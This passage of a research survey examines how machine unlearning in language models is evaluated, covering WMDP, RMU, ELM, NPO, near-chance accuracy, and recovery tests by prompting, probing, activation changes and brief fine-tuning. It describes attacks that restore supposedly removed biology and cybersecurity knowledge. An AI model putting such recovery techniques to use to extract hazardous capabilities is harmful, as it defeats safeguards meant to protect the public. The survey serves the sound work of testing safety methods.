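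Thudi and colleagues conclude that defining deletion by the final weights alone is self-contradictory, because an unchanged model can count as both altered and unaltered. This does not undermine the definitions of Ginart and Guo in the same way, because they compare the distributions of models that two procedures produce. Thudi and colleagues respond that a developer could also match the distribution by choosing how often to draw each substitute batch. But that would be a different training procedure from the one the definition fixes in advance.

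Still, an outsider has only the weights, and comparing them with a retrained model's cannot show which procedure produced them, because the altered model could be close to the retrained one by coincidence or by design. Thudi and colleagues therefore want developers to show, under outside audit, that they ran a particular deletion algorithm. They suggest that developers could do this with cryptographic proofs that a computation used only certain data.

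### Knowledge that the retrained model keeps

Suppose a developer deletes every document that contains a certain person's phone number and retrains the model. Retraining removes the influence of those documents, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that the new model may still produce the number, because it can generalize from other documents that show what phone numbers look like. Researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard" of unlearning, and the paper puts the term in quotation marks for this reason.

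They illustrate this with CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training images all have Creative Commons licences. Its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse but includes people's own photographs, some taken at places like Disney World, and the generator can draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse. Similarly, a model retrained without one person's records may have learned from the records of similar people, so a user who supplies that person's address and background in a prompt might still get a good guess about their health.

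The retrained model also depends on what the developer includes in the forget set, so different choices give different yardsticks. If someone asks for the deletion of their photographs, the developer has to decide whether to include family pictures, or pictures in which the person appears in the background. To make a model forget Spiderman, a developer could remove the official images but keep photographs of people in Halloween costumes, or could remove everything about comic books and spiders.

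Even invented facts, such as those about the fictional authors in *TOFU*, can be partly predictable. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, a model trained without the forget set had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forget answers, compared with about 8 nats on new questions about things no model had learned. The benchmark's answers follow a recognizable style, so a model trained on the other fictional authors can guess much of what it was never told. A tester without a retrained model who used the new questions as the baseline would expect more forgetting than retraining achieves. In the experiment, such a test rejected all of the altered models.

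The same work proves that this problem can make it impossible to choose a good altered model without a retrained one. Two situations can produce identical measurements even though the retained documents imply the forgotten fact in only one of them. The right amount of forgetting is smaller in that situation, so a rule that uses only the measurements will choose the same model in both and be wrong in one. The work also offers a way to spot facts that the model can infer. The method puts the supporting evidence for a fact into the prompt of the model from before it learned the fact, then compares that model's loss with the loss of the model that learned it. In a controlled experiment, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true difference, but it did not show which unlearning method to choose.

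Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model may still answer questions about the forgotten material, and may make up plausible answers where it lacks evidence, but they reply that retrain equivalence is a claim about the influence of certain data. If a fact also appears in documents that the developer is allowed to use, a correctly altered model should be able to answer from them. Bogen and colleagues describe a kind of request for which this is enough, where someone who never consented to the use of their data may have no objection to inferences drawn from the data of people who did.

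The reply is less helpful when the aim is to keep dangerous information from users. A developer whose altered model perfectly matches the retrained one has removed the influence of the specialist virology documents, but users can still get any dangerous answer the remaining textbooks support.

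## What does near-random accuracy on the forgotten material show?

A developer who wants to keep dangerous answers from users can quiz the altered model directly, and it should do no better than guessing. Questions about hazardous knowledge usually come from the WMDP benchmark. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, measures forgetting by accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, and what the model has kept by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge covering 57 subjects.

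### The WMDP questions

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. Li and colleagues chose topics close to the most sensitive knowledge, or forming part of it, to avoid revealing that knowledge. They also focused on offensive knowledge, because a model that forgot biosafety procedures would be less useful to people with good intentions.

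As a check that the public questions are a fair proxy, models were also tested on 122 biology questions judged too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. On a set this small, a guesser's score typically varies by about four points from chance, so the check would have missed small differences.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They do not claim that a model with a high score could help, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

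The tester compares the probabilities a model gives to A, B, C and D as the next word and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer. This produces an answer to every question, even when the model would refuse to answer a user.

### How RMU lowers the score

The method published with WMDP is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It picks one layer of the model and draws a random vector u, which stays fixed. It then trains the model to minimize the sum of two losses:

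forget loss = average over forget texts x of ‖M(x) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain texts x of ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖²

Here M(x) is the altered model's representation of x at the chosen layer, M₀(x) is the original model's, and c sets the length of the target vector. The weight α balances the retain loss against the forget loss.

Suppose the representations have two features, and two sentences about different viruses start at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, training pulls both sentences toward (6, 8). The later layers, which had used the difference between the two vectors to tell the sentences apart, now receive nearly the same input for both. The retain loss keeps sentences about football close to their original positions. The two virus sentences may still end up at slightly different points, such as (5.8, 7.9) and (6.1, 7.8), so some of the difference can survive.

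RMU also changes only some of the layers. Anything that the other layers had stored about viruses remains in their weights.

The first version of the WMDP paper used a related method called CUT, which steered the model's activations toward a direction meant to represent ignorance. Li and colleagues found this direction by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert at" a topic from those for "You are a novice at" the same topic. RMU replaced this direction with a random one. The table shows the first version's accuracy, in percent, for two open models with 7 and 34 billion weights. SCRUB is the method that the attacks on image classifiers tested.

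| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B. It scored 29.9 percent on WMDP-Bio, compared with 64.4 percent for the original model, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent.

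MMLU's average over 57 subjects can hide a large loss in one or two. Li and colleagues found that CUT greatly reduced accuracy on the virology and computer security questions, which cover introductory material that they wanted the model to keep. Their retain set was general Wikipedia text, so training did not teach the model to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary virology. They had also collected retain texts on related subjects, but CUT worked better without them, apparently because training on them restored some of the forgotten material.

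### How close 29.9 percent is to chance

Someone who guesses on n four-option questions has an expected score of 25 percent, with a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

On the 1,273 biology questions, the standard error of a random guesser's score is 1.2 percentage points, so about 95 percent of guessers would score between 22.6 and 27.4 percent. The RMU model scored 29.9 percent, four standard errors above chance. A guesser would do that well less than once in 20,000 attempts.

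By the same calculation, the standard error for the cybersecurity questions in the table is 1.0 point, so Zephyr's 24.9 percent after CUT is about what guessing would give. The other three scores after CUT are 3.5 to 5 standard errors above chance, although Li and colleagues describe all of them as near random.

A score above chance does not have to mean much remaining knowledge. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

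s = k + (1 − k)/4

By this formula, the original Zephyr could answer about 53 percent of the biology questions without guessing, and the RMU model could answer about 6.5 percent, or about 80 questions. The formula is crude because partial knowledge can also let a model rule out one or two options.

Prompt wording adds uncertainty that the standard error does not include. Three teams measured the original Zephyr-7B on WMDP-Bio and got 64.4, 65.5 and 66.3 percent. A developer who reports 26 percent with one prompt might have reported 28 percent with another.

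Small test sets make near-random accuracy easy to claim. With 100 questions, the standard error is 4.3 points, so a score of 29.9 percent would be well within the range expected from guessing.

### Why 25 percent may be the wrong target

A retrained model can score above 25 percent by drawing on other documents. On a multiple-choice quiz, it can also use surface cues, for example if the right option tends to be the longest or one of the wrong options makes no sense.

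Suppose a model trained without the specialist documents can rule out one wrong option on half of the questions. It guesses among three options on those and among four on the rest, so it should score about 29.2 percent. The RMU model's 29.9 percent would nearly match that. A score of 25 percent would suggest that unlearning had also damaged general biology knowledge. If the model trained without the documents scored 40 percent, 29.9 percent would be much too low.

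The loss of introductory virology under CUT suggests that methods that push the score toward chance can overshoot in this way. A developer worried about weapons may accept some overshoot, but it is an error for one who has promised to remove only certain documents.

### Scoring 25 percent with the knowledge intact

A model can also score 25 percent without losing any knowledge, for example by always giving the same letter. Suppose unlearning adds 10 to the model's score for the letter C whenever a question concerns viruses. The model then answers C every time, and if C is right for a quarter of the questions, it gets 25 percent. Its scores on one question might be 2 for A, 5 for B, 11 for C and 2 for D. A tester who can see the scores for the whole quiz would notice that C is about 10 points too high on every question. Subtracting 10 from C's score makes B the highest, and B is the answer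 the model would have given before unlearning.

A model can also score near chance while still knowing the answers if it scrambles its last step. On a four-option test, for example, it might work out the right option and then move forward by zero, one, two or three letters, depending on how many words the question contains. If the four shifts are equally common, it answers a quarter of the questions correctly. Anyone who discovered the rule could undo it and recover every answer.

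Real methods do not follow such neat rules, but *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) reports something similar for RMU. The paper compares the scores that Llama 3 8B gave to the four letters before and after unlearning. After RMU, the scores looked fairly similar to the original model's, but their order had changed.

A model may also fail only on questions worded like its unlearning data, as many models did in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*. It will then score near chance on a quiz that uses the same wording.

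Łucki and colleagues showed how little can be inferred from the score about what happened inside the model. They used GPT-4 to write questions from WMDP's hazardous documents and trained Zephyr-7B to prefer a refusal to the correct answer, a standard form of safety training. The resulting model scored 27.9 percent on WMDP-Bio, two points closer to chance than RMU, even though the scoring method ignores refusals. The training penalized correct answers as well as rewarding refusals, so it probably lowered the probability of the right letter. It also reduced general ability more than RMU did, lowering the MMLU score from 58.1 to 49.7 percent. Judged by hazardous-knowledge accuracy alone, refusal training still looks like the better way to remove knowledge. Both models regained most of their lost accuracy after a little further training on unrelated text.

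### Scores below chance

A model that answers every four-option question wrong has forgotten less thoroughly than one that guesses at random. Guessing gets about a quarter of the answers right, so a model needs some information about the right answers to avoid them all. Someone who ruled out the option the model chose and guessed among the other three would score 33 percent on average.

Suppose the four options are equally likely to be right, and a model chooses the right one with probability a and each wrong one equally often. The information that its choice carries about the right answer, in bits, is

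I(a) = 2 + a·log₂(a) + (1 − a)·log₂((1 − a)/3)

Identifying the correct answer among four options takes 2 bits of information. At an accuracy of 0.25, a model's choice provides none of that information. At an accuracy of 0, it provides 0.42 bits, almost as much as the 0.50 bits at 0.644, the original Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

The model's full ranking of the options can reveal more than its first choice. If unlearning pushes the right answer to the bottom every time, a tester can get every question right by picking the option the model rates least likely. The previous section's method of subtracting 10 from the scores of the right words would fail this way on a multiple-choice quiz.

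Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, tested for this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both images and text. They trained it on profiles of invented people with photographs, then made it forget 5 percent of the profiles with a method that lowers the probability of the target answers and separately teaches the model to say that it doesn't know. They count the forgetting as successful if the right answer consistently ranks neither first nor last among the options.

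The altered model answered only 5 percent of ordinary multiple-choice questions correctly, largely because it often refused to choose. When the researchers made it choose, the right answer ranked first on 15.8 percent of the questions, second on 30.0 percent, third on 30.0 percent and last on 24.2 percent. The right answer's average rank was 2.63, compared with 1.47 before unlearning and 2.5 for a random order.

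Since 15.8 percent is below chance, they looked for ways to exploit it. An attacker who always picked the option the model ranked in a certain place, choosing the best rank after seeing the results, would score 30.0 percent. Someone guessing at random, with the same choice of rank, would do at least as well 47 percent of the time (p = 0.473). Ruling out the model's first choice and guessing among the rest gives 28.1 percent. In case the model favoured certain letters, they also rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position, and the model then averaged 27.7 percent.

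These results are less conclusive than they seem. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 120 questions, on which a guesser's score has a standard error of 4 points. An attacker's rule would have had to score about 35 percent to count as evidence of remaining knowledge, so the test could have missed a smaller advantage.

Chen and colleagues also tested a method that steers the model's activations toward refusal. The method did well on the usual measures, but the model picked the right answer 45.8 percent of the time when it could no longer refuse.

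A score well below chance may also mean only that the model isn't answering. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, counted an answer as correct only if the model produced the right letter, and the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored 14.6 percent on WMDP-Bio. On most questions it didn't produce any of the four letters, and when it did, it was right 39.1 percent of the time. These two figures imply that it chose a letter on about 37 percent of the questions. If it had guessed at random on the others, it would have scored about 30 percent, almost the same as the 29.9 percent that Łucki and colleagues got by taking the most probable letter. The two teams used different prompts, so the close match may be partly luck. Testers should report how often the model answers along with its accuracy.

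### Rewording the questions

Doshi and Stickland tried several ways of getting altered models to answer WMDP questions. They put five solved questions from another subject before each question, translated the questions, or replaced technical terms with common words. Some of these changes raised accuracy sharply. For example, after unlearning by a form of gradient ascent, Llama 3 8B scored 3.0 percent on the biology questions in English and 37.4 percent in Hindi.

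Much of this increase came from the model answering more questions. It chose a letter on only about 5 percent of the questions in English, compared with 77 percent in Hindi. Still, it was right on 48.6 percent of the questions it answered in Hindi, which is more than guessing would produce. The evidence against RMU is weaker. With five solved law questions in the prompt, the overall accuracy of the RMU version of Zephyr rose from 14.6 to 27.4 percent, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 39.1 to 35.0 percent. None of the paper's prompts recovered a meaningful amount from the RMU version of Llama on WMDP.

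Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tested rewording more systematically, using open questions about historical events and public figures. For the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, they listed 25 facts and wrote three types of question about each one:

- A direct question names the topic, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart.
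- A reverse question gives the fact and wants the topic, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
- An indirect question leaves out the name, such as how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 happened.

Each question came in 15 versions, and a fact counted as forgotten only if no version drew it out. The researchers first unlearned the topic from a 3-billion-weight Llama model using only direct questions. The table shows the percentage of facts that each model still knew. NPO (negative preference optimization) trains a model to give the forget texts a lower probability than the original model did. Its loss levels off, which makes the model less likely to collapse than under gradient ascent. JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, trains the model to refuse.

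| Model | Direct questions | Direct and indirect | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| After NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 |
| After RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 |
| After JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A tester who had used only direct questions would have concluded that RMU removed nearly everything. The 80 percent on indirect questions is strong evidence that it did not, because those questions require the same facts as the direct ones. The 100 percent on reverse questions is weaker evidence, because the answer to every reverse question is the topic itself. A model that had lost the details but still connected shuttle accidents with Challenger could do well.

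The errors suggest that RMU's effect depended on the shuttle's name. Both types of question that drew out the facts omit it. When asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", the RMU model produced gibberish. It also answered none of the questions about the shuttle's earlier history, while the original model answered 44 percent. The RMU model had stopped answering harmless questions about the shuttle but still held most of the facts it was supposed to forget.

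When the researchers added reverse questions and a wider range of retained facts to the training data, NPO's score on reverse questions fell from 92 percent to 0. RMU hardly improved. The model still answered direct and indirect questions correctly for 68 percent of the facts, and reverse questions for 96 percent. These figures come from one small model and 25 facts on one topic, so each fact accounts for 4 percentage points.

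### Answers in the model's own words

Multiple-choice questions let a model pick an answer it could not have produced, and they don't show whether it can still write a sensible sentence. Fan and colleagues therefore also had altered versions of Llama 3 8B write answers to the WMDP questions, and a second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The unaltered Llama 3 8B passed on 70 percent of the questions.

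NPO and RMU scored almost the same on multiple choice, at 28 and 27 percent, but in writing NPO passed on 2 percent and RMU on 16 percent. The result was similar with a larger judge and with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

NPO's lower score is not clear evidence of better removal. In Fan and colleagues' example, the NPO model repeats a meaningless string, and the RMU model writes a sentence that makes no sense. NPO had lowered the scores of all four answer letters to a similar low level, below those of the meaningless text the model now produced. NPO also did more damage elsewhere. Its model scored 46 percent on MMLU, against 60 percent for RMU's, and lost even more ability on tests that require written answers, such as mathematics problems. A model that can't write a coherent reply will fail an open question whether or not it has the knowledge.

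RMU's 16 percent on written answers is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect hidden knowledge or random copying. By the formula for knowing and guessing, a model that scores 27 percent on multiple choice knows about 3 percent of the answers, so 16 percent in writing suggests hidden knowledge. But in the printed example, the prompt includes the four options for both kinds of answer, and a model that copies one at random will sometimes be right. Leaving out the options would rule this out, and a tester would then only have to allow for what a model could infer from its other knowledge.

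Testing with written answers instead of multiple choice can also change which method looks best. Fan and colleagues found that refusal-based methods generally did worse than the others on multiple choice, but the refusal-based methods' scores on written answers ranged from 7 percent to 38 percent.

### Recitation goes before knowledge

A model can stop reciting a text before it forgets what the text is about. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, examined models whose weights lie on a straight line between the original model and the altered one:

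θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ₀ + t·θᵤ

Here θ₀ is the original weights, θᵤ is the weights after unlearning, and t runs from 0 to 1. They tested points along the line on *MUSE*, the benchmark of books and news articles, which separately measures how closely a model reproduces a forgotten text and how well it answers questions about it.

Along much of the line, the models behaved almost like the original. Then they reproduced less text verbatim, and their answers to questions got worse only later. Cheng and Amiri describe this as suppressing first and unlearning later.

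The experiment shows that some models on the line between the original and the altered one have largely stopped reciting the text but can still answer questions about it. A developer who tested such a model only for copied passages would report a successful removal. The experiment does not show that models forget in this order during unlearning, because training moves the weights along a curve, not along this line.

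## How do recovery tests rank by the tester's access?

Even when a model scores near chance on a quiz, someone who can read its activations or change its weights may still be able to recover the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* sorts testers into three groups, following a convention from research on attacks against machine learning. A black-box tester can only send prompts and read the outputs. A grey-box tester also knows facts about the model, such as its architecture or that it has undergone unlearning. A white-box tester can access the weights and activations. According to the survey, most published evaluations of unlearning assume a black-box tester.

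### From questions to further training

The table below lists eight kinds of recovery test, roughly in order of the access they need, with the budgets researchers have given them. Most of the computing figures come from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), who ran 11 tests on 65 altered models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. A forward pass runs the model on an input, and a backward pass calculates how the result would change if the weights or activations changed slightly.

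| Test | Access | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | The model's answers | One prompt per question |
| Varied prompts | The model's answers | Up to about 15 versions of each question |
| Output probabilities | The probability of each possible next word | One prompt per question |
| Linear probe | Activations, to read | Labelled examples, enough to fit one coefficient per feature |
| Nonlinear probe | Activations, to read | Labelled examples, enough to fit a small neural network |
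| Changes to activations | Activations, to read and overwrite | About 600 forward and 600 backward passes |
| Brief further training | The weights, or a service that trains the model on request | 1 to 50 training steps on 5 to 400 examples |
| Long training on related data | The same | 1,000 examples or more |

Tests that require more access to the model can take less computation. Che and colleagues needed between 630 and 25,600 forward passes for each automated search for a prompt that would bring the knowledge back. In their summary, they report that their brief training runs took between 1 and 16 forward passes and the same number of backward passes, although their list of settings includes runs of 50 steps.

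Automated prompt searches are hard to place in the table because finding a prompt can take much more access than using it. The search that Łucki and colleagues ran on Zephyr-7B compared the altered model's activations with those of the original model. Anyone who can send text to the altered model can then use the prompt that such a search finds.

### Why the ranking is only partial

Let R(T) be the highest score on the forget-set questions that any tester in a class T can reach. If T contains another class S, every tester in S also belongs to T, so

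R(S) ≤ R(T)

If nobody in T can get a model above 30 percent, nobody in S can either, so resistance to a strong class of testers shows more than resistance to a weak one.

Some classes in the table contain others. A tester who sees the probability of every next word also sees which word is most probable. The class of small neural networks includes networks that behave like linear probes. A tester with time for 1,000 training steps can stop after ten.

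A linear probe and a prompt are not related in this way. The probe reads activations that ordinary users don't see, but it can only compute a weighted sum of them. Someone writing a prompt can't see inside the model, but changing the prompt changes the input to every layer, and the whole network processes the new input.

Probing and prompting can therefore each succeed where the other fails. If a model works out the answer to a virology question at layer 15 but its last layers always replace the answer with a refusal, a probe at layer 15 finds the answer and no prompt does. If a model instead stops processing a question normally whenever it recognizes the topic, no layer holds the answer to the plainly worded question. A probe then finds nothing, but a prompt that disguises the topic gets the answer.

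Some kinds of access cannot be ranked against each other, because each allows something the other does not. Some companies let customers train a model through an online service without seeing its activations, while an auditor might have permission to read the activations but not to train the model.

A tester with the weights and an unlimited budget could do everything on the list. The tests that researchers actually run are narrower. For example, they might train a model for 16 steps and then ask it the ordinary questions, which doesn't cover testers who would spend time searching for a better prompt.

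A study also tries only a few members of each class, so its best score is a lower limit on R(T). A fourth training run might succeed after three have failed. Further training can itself teach a model some of the answers, so a tester may accept a score of 40 percent after training. Passing that test guarantees that weaker testers in the same class score at most 40 percent, but they could still score well above 25 percent.

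### RMU on Zephyr-7B

RMU, which drives a model's activations on hazardous text toward a random vector, has gone through more of these tests than most methods. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested unlearned models on about ten variations of the WMDP biology questions, such as rewordings and translations. None raised the accuracy of RMU models much. Scores were similar whether the researchers used the answer letter each model wrote or the letter it assigned the highest probability. Linear probes on the activations of the RMU version of Zephyr-7B recovered nothing useful at any layer.

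On this evidence, Jang and colleagues describe RMU's removal of knowledge as robust. Łucki and colleagues had already tested RMU with more access to the model. The table shows the percentage of WMDP biology questions that Zephyr-7B answered correctly in their tests after RMU, after NPO (which lowers the probability of the forget texts) and after ordinary refusal training. They ran only the first two tests in the table on the unaltered model.

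| Test | Original | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question, most probable letter | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading activations, best layer | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Prompt found by automated search | – | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Removing a small share of the weights | – | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Changing activations | – | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Training on 5 forget-set examples | – | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
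| Training on 10 retained examples | – | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

The RMU model stayed close to chance when testers only read its activations. When they changed the activations, it did as well as the original model, even though its weights had not changed. The knowledge must therefore still have been in the weights. Probes missed it because they read what the model has computed from a particular input, and on hazardous questions RMU scrambles the input to the later layers. Neither team tried a nonlinear probe on RMU. Such a probe might have picked up some of the differences the scrambling left, but it would still have been reading scrambled activations.

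The 64.7 percent figure overstates what an outsider could do, because the testers used the original model to choose which changes to make. Someone who has the original model doesn't need to recover anything from the altered one. Without the original, the same kind of test reached between 52.5 and 54.6 percent.

Brief training required access only to the altered model. Five examples from the forget set brought RMU to 62.4 percent, and ten examples from the retain set, which does not contain the hazardous material, brought it to 61.6 percent. General ability fell by less than two points in the runs on ten retained examples. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, attribute the 62.4 percent to retained examples, but the original table gives the forget set as the source. The difference matters because examples from the forget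 set are more likely to teach a model something new. With 1,000 retained examples, all three altered models recovered fully.

The same pattern appeared on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 42.6 percent. The RMU model scored 27.7 percent before any recovery test and 41.7 percent after training on five forget-set examples.

The ranking of the three methods also changes with the tester's access. Testers who read activations recovered the least information from RMU and the most from refusal training. When testers changed activations or trained the model, they recovered the most from RMU and the least from NPO. A developer who compared the methods only by reading activations would therefore have picked RMU, the easiest to reverse. NPO's resistance may partly reflect damage to the model, though, which scored 52.1 percent on MMLU, compared with 58.1 for the original,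 and fell to 45.6 when its activations were changed.

A model can also regain its multiple-choice score without fully regaining its original abilities. After the automated search, the RMU model could hold a conversation about WMDP questions again, but its replies were often wrong and overconfident. Feng and colleagues found that a prompt of this kind restored accuracy almost to its original level when they took the most probable letter, but barely raised it when the model had to write the answer as text.

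### A method that failed at the prompt stage

ELM (erasure of language memory) trains a model to respond to a topic as a model without the knowledge would. On plain WMDP biology questions, Jang and colleagues found that the ELM version of Zephyr-7B scored about 30 percent, the same as the RMU version. The ELM version also seemed to behave better, giving one of the four answer letters on 90 percent of the questions, compared with 40 percent for RMU.

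One of the prompt variations then raised ELM's accuracy to 57.3 percent, compared with 66.5 percent for the original model. The tester needed access only to the model's answers. ELM models built on Mistral and Llama 3 also recovered some accuracy, so the weakness was not limited to Zephyr.

The prompt variation that worked also made linear probes on the ELM model's activations accurate, because it led the model to compute the answers again and the probes could then read them. A tester who used a probe only on the plain questions would therefore have underestimated how much knowledge the ELM model retained, even though probing requires much more access than prompting.

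Che and colleagues ran five prompt-based tests on their own ELM version of Llama 3 8B, and the best reached only 38 percent. They had also tried translated prompts and prompts with many worked examples, but dropped them because they never worked. The gap between 38 and 57.3 percent suggests that the best of five prompt tests is a weak estimate of what the best prompt could do, but it does not measure how much the five tests missed, because the two ELM models differ.

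### Do tests on the weights bound the weaker ones?

An evaluator who can't try every prompt might hope that brief training shows the most that any prompt could recover. Che and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge, saved eight versions of the model during each training run, and added one model that other researchers had released, for 65 in total. Five of their tests used only prompts, and the other six changed the model's activations or weights.

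The table gives the version of each model that best balances forgetting and general ability. Representation rerouting (RR) trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text point in a direction unrelated to their original one.

| Model | Plain WMDP biology questions | Best prompt test | Best test that changes activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
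| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |

RR had looked the most successful of the eight. It scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means chance accuracy on the hazardous questions with no loss elsewhere. The prompt tests barely changed its accuracy on those questions, but the best of the other six tests raised it from 26 to 66 percent. The original model, in the first row, had no information removed, and its accuracy still rose by five points under the best prompt. A similar rise in an altered model may therefore not mean that knowledge has returned.

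Across all 65 models, the better of two kinds of training test matched or beat the best prompt test in 64 cases. The team then used a prompt test from the UK government's AI Security Institute that the researchers who built the altered models had no access to. Training matched or beat it in 60 cases. Feng and colleagues cite this work as establishing that training sets an upper bound on the success of other tests. The five exceptions show that this bound usually holds but is not guaranteed. The partial order would lead one to expect this, because a few steps of training followed by ordinary questions do not include every prompt that someone might write.

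The evidence for the practical bound also comes from a narrow set of models. All 65 started from the same Llama model, and nearly all are snapshots from eight training runs, so neighbouring snapshots may behave alike. Che and colleagues do not use their correlations for formal significance tests, because the models are not independent.

Training usually recovered more than the prompts did, but gentler tests better predicted which models would be weak against prompts. Changing activations, removing some weights and training briefly on unrelated Wikipedia text all correlated with the success of the prompt tests. In a regression with four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case prompt results was 0.77 when the predictors were other prompt tests, and 0.83 when they could also include tests that change activations or weights.

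The prompt tests correlated strongly with one another, at between 0.78 and 0.97, so an evaluator who has run one automated prompt search learns fairly little from running another and more from a different kind of test. The correlations were weaker across subject matter. Success at recovering WMDP answers only weakly predicted the models' performance on the institute's own biology evaluation.

### Changing activations in several languages

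The RMU results came from one model family and one kind of knowledge. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, used changes to activations in a more controlled setting. They translated *TOFU*, the benchmark of invented authors, from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and a Gemma model with 9 billion to answer questions about the invented authors, then trained both to say they did not know the answers for two of the authors, or 1 percent. A separate language model judged whether each answer had the same meaning as the correct one. In English, the Qwen model's score on the forgotten authors fell from 93 to about 3.

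To try to recover the forgotten information, they made the model forget a different group of authors and measured how this changed its activations on English questions at each layer. The average change at a layer gives a direction, called a *steering vector*. They subtracted this vector from the first altered model's activations as it answered questions about the two forgotten authors.

This recovered about 50 percent of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in Gemma. Although the direction came only from English questions, it also recovered part of what Qwen had lost in the other four languages, most of all in Chinese. Random directions of the same size recovered much less. Because the direction came from other authors, it could hardly have contained the forgotten facts, so the facts must still have been in the model.

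The figures are an upper estimate, as Xiang and colleagues point out. They tuned the intervention's strength on the forgotten questions themselves, which an outsider could not do without the answers. An outsider would also need the model from before unlearning to find the direction. The forget set was small, with 40 questions in each language.

### Forecasting which models will recover

Training hundreds of candidate models to see what information returns is laborious. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a measurement taken before this training could predict the result. They examined 398 publicly released models, each altered by one of eight methods to forget 10 percent of the authors in *TOFU*.

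Their measure, J-Access, uses questions that allude to a forgotten author without giving the name. It translates the activations in the middle and later layers into words, by estimating how the rest of the network would transform them, and checks whether part of the name appears among the ten highest-ranked words. It counts only questions on which the model itself does not produce the name. If A is the share of these questions on which the name turns up, the score is

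(A of altered model − A of retrained model) ÷ (A of original model − A of retrained model)

If the name turns up on 80 percent of the questions in the original model, 20 percent in a model trained without those authors, and 62 percent in the altered one, the score is (62 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20), or 0.7. A score of 0 means the name turns up as often as in the retrained model, and a score of 1 means it turns up as often as in the original. The median score of the 398 models was 0.69, and in 85 percent of them the name turned up more often than in the retrained model.

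Song and colleagues then trained a sample of the models on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested each one on held-out facts about the others. They gave the retrained model the same training and subtracted the share of facts it appeared to recover. Models with higher scores beforehand recovered more facts, with a rank correlation of 0.35, and needed fewer training steps to do so, with a correlation of −0.70. A version of the measure that also checked for words from the answers better predicted how many facts a model recovered. Within each unlearning method, its correlation with recovery averaged 0.71.

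The forecast is weakest among models that passed the usual test of forgetting, where its correlation with recovery was only 0.18. Developers need the forecast most for these models, because they would rarely consider releasing a model that failed the test.

J-Access predicted which facts would return no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.504. The best of the other signals, the probability that the model assigned to the right answer before the training, reached only 0.582. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route that the model uses to retrieve many facts, and that training on a few authors reopens it for all those facts. J-Access would then measure how thoroughly the route is blocked, which is a property of the whole model. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly.

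They also tried to use the measure as a training target. When they added a penalty for a high J-Access score to unlearning, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that came back after further training rose from 28.3 to 38.7 percent. The models had learned to keep the name out of the places the measure covers. A second measure, which estimates how deep the removal goes by replacing activations in one run of a model with those from another, hardly changed during this training. It had also separated the models better. Some of the models had been altered by gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. Among these, the models rated as deeply altered recovered 2.5 percent of the facts, while those rated as shallowly altered recovered 80 percent.

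## When does a recovery test reveal old knowledge, and when does it teach it again?

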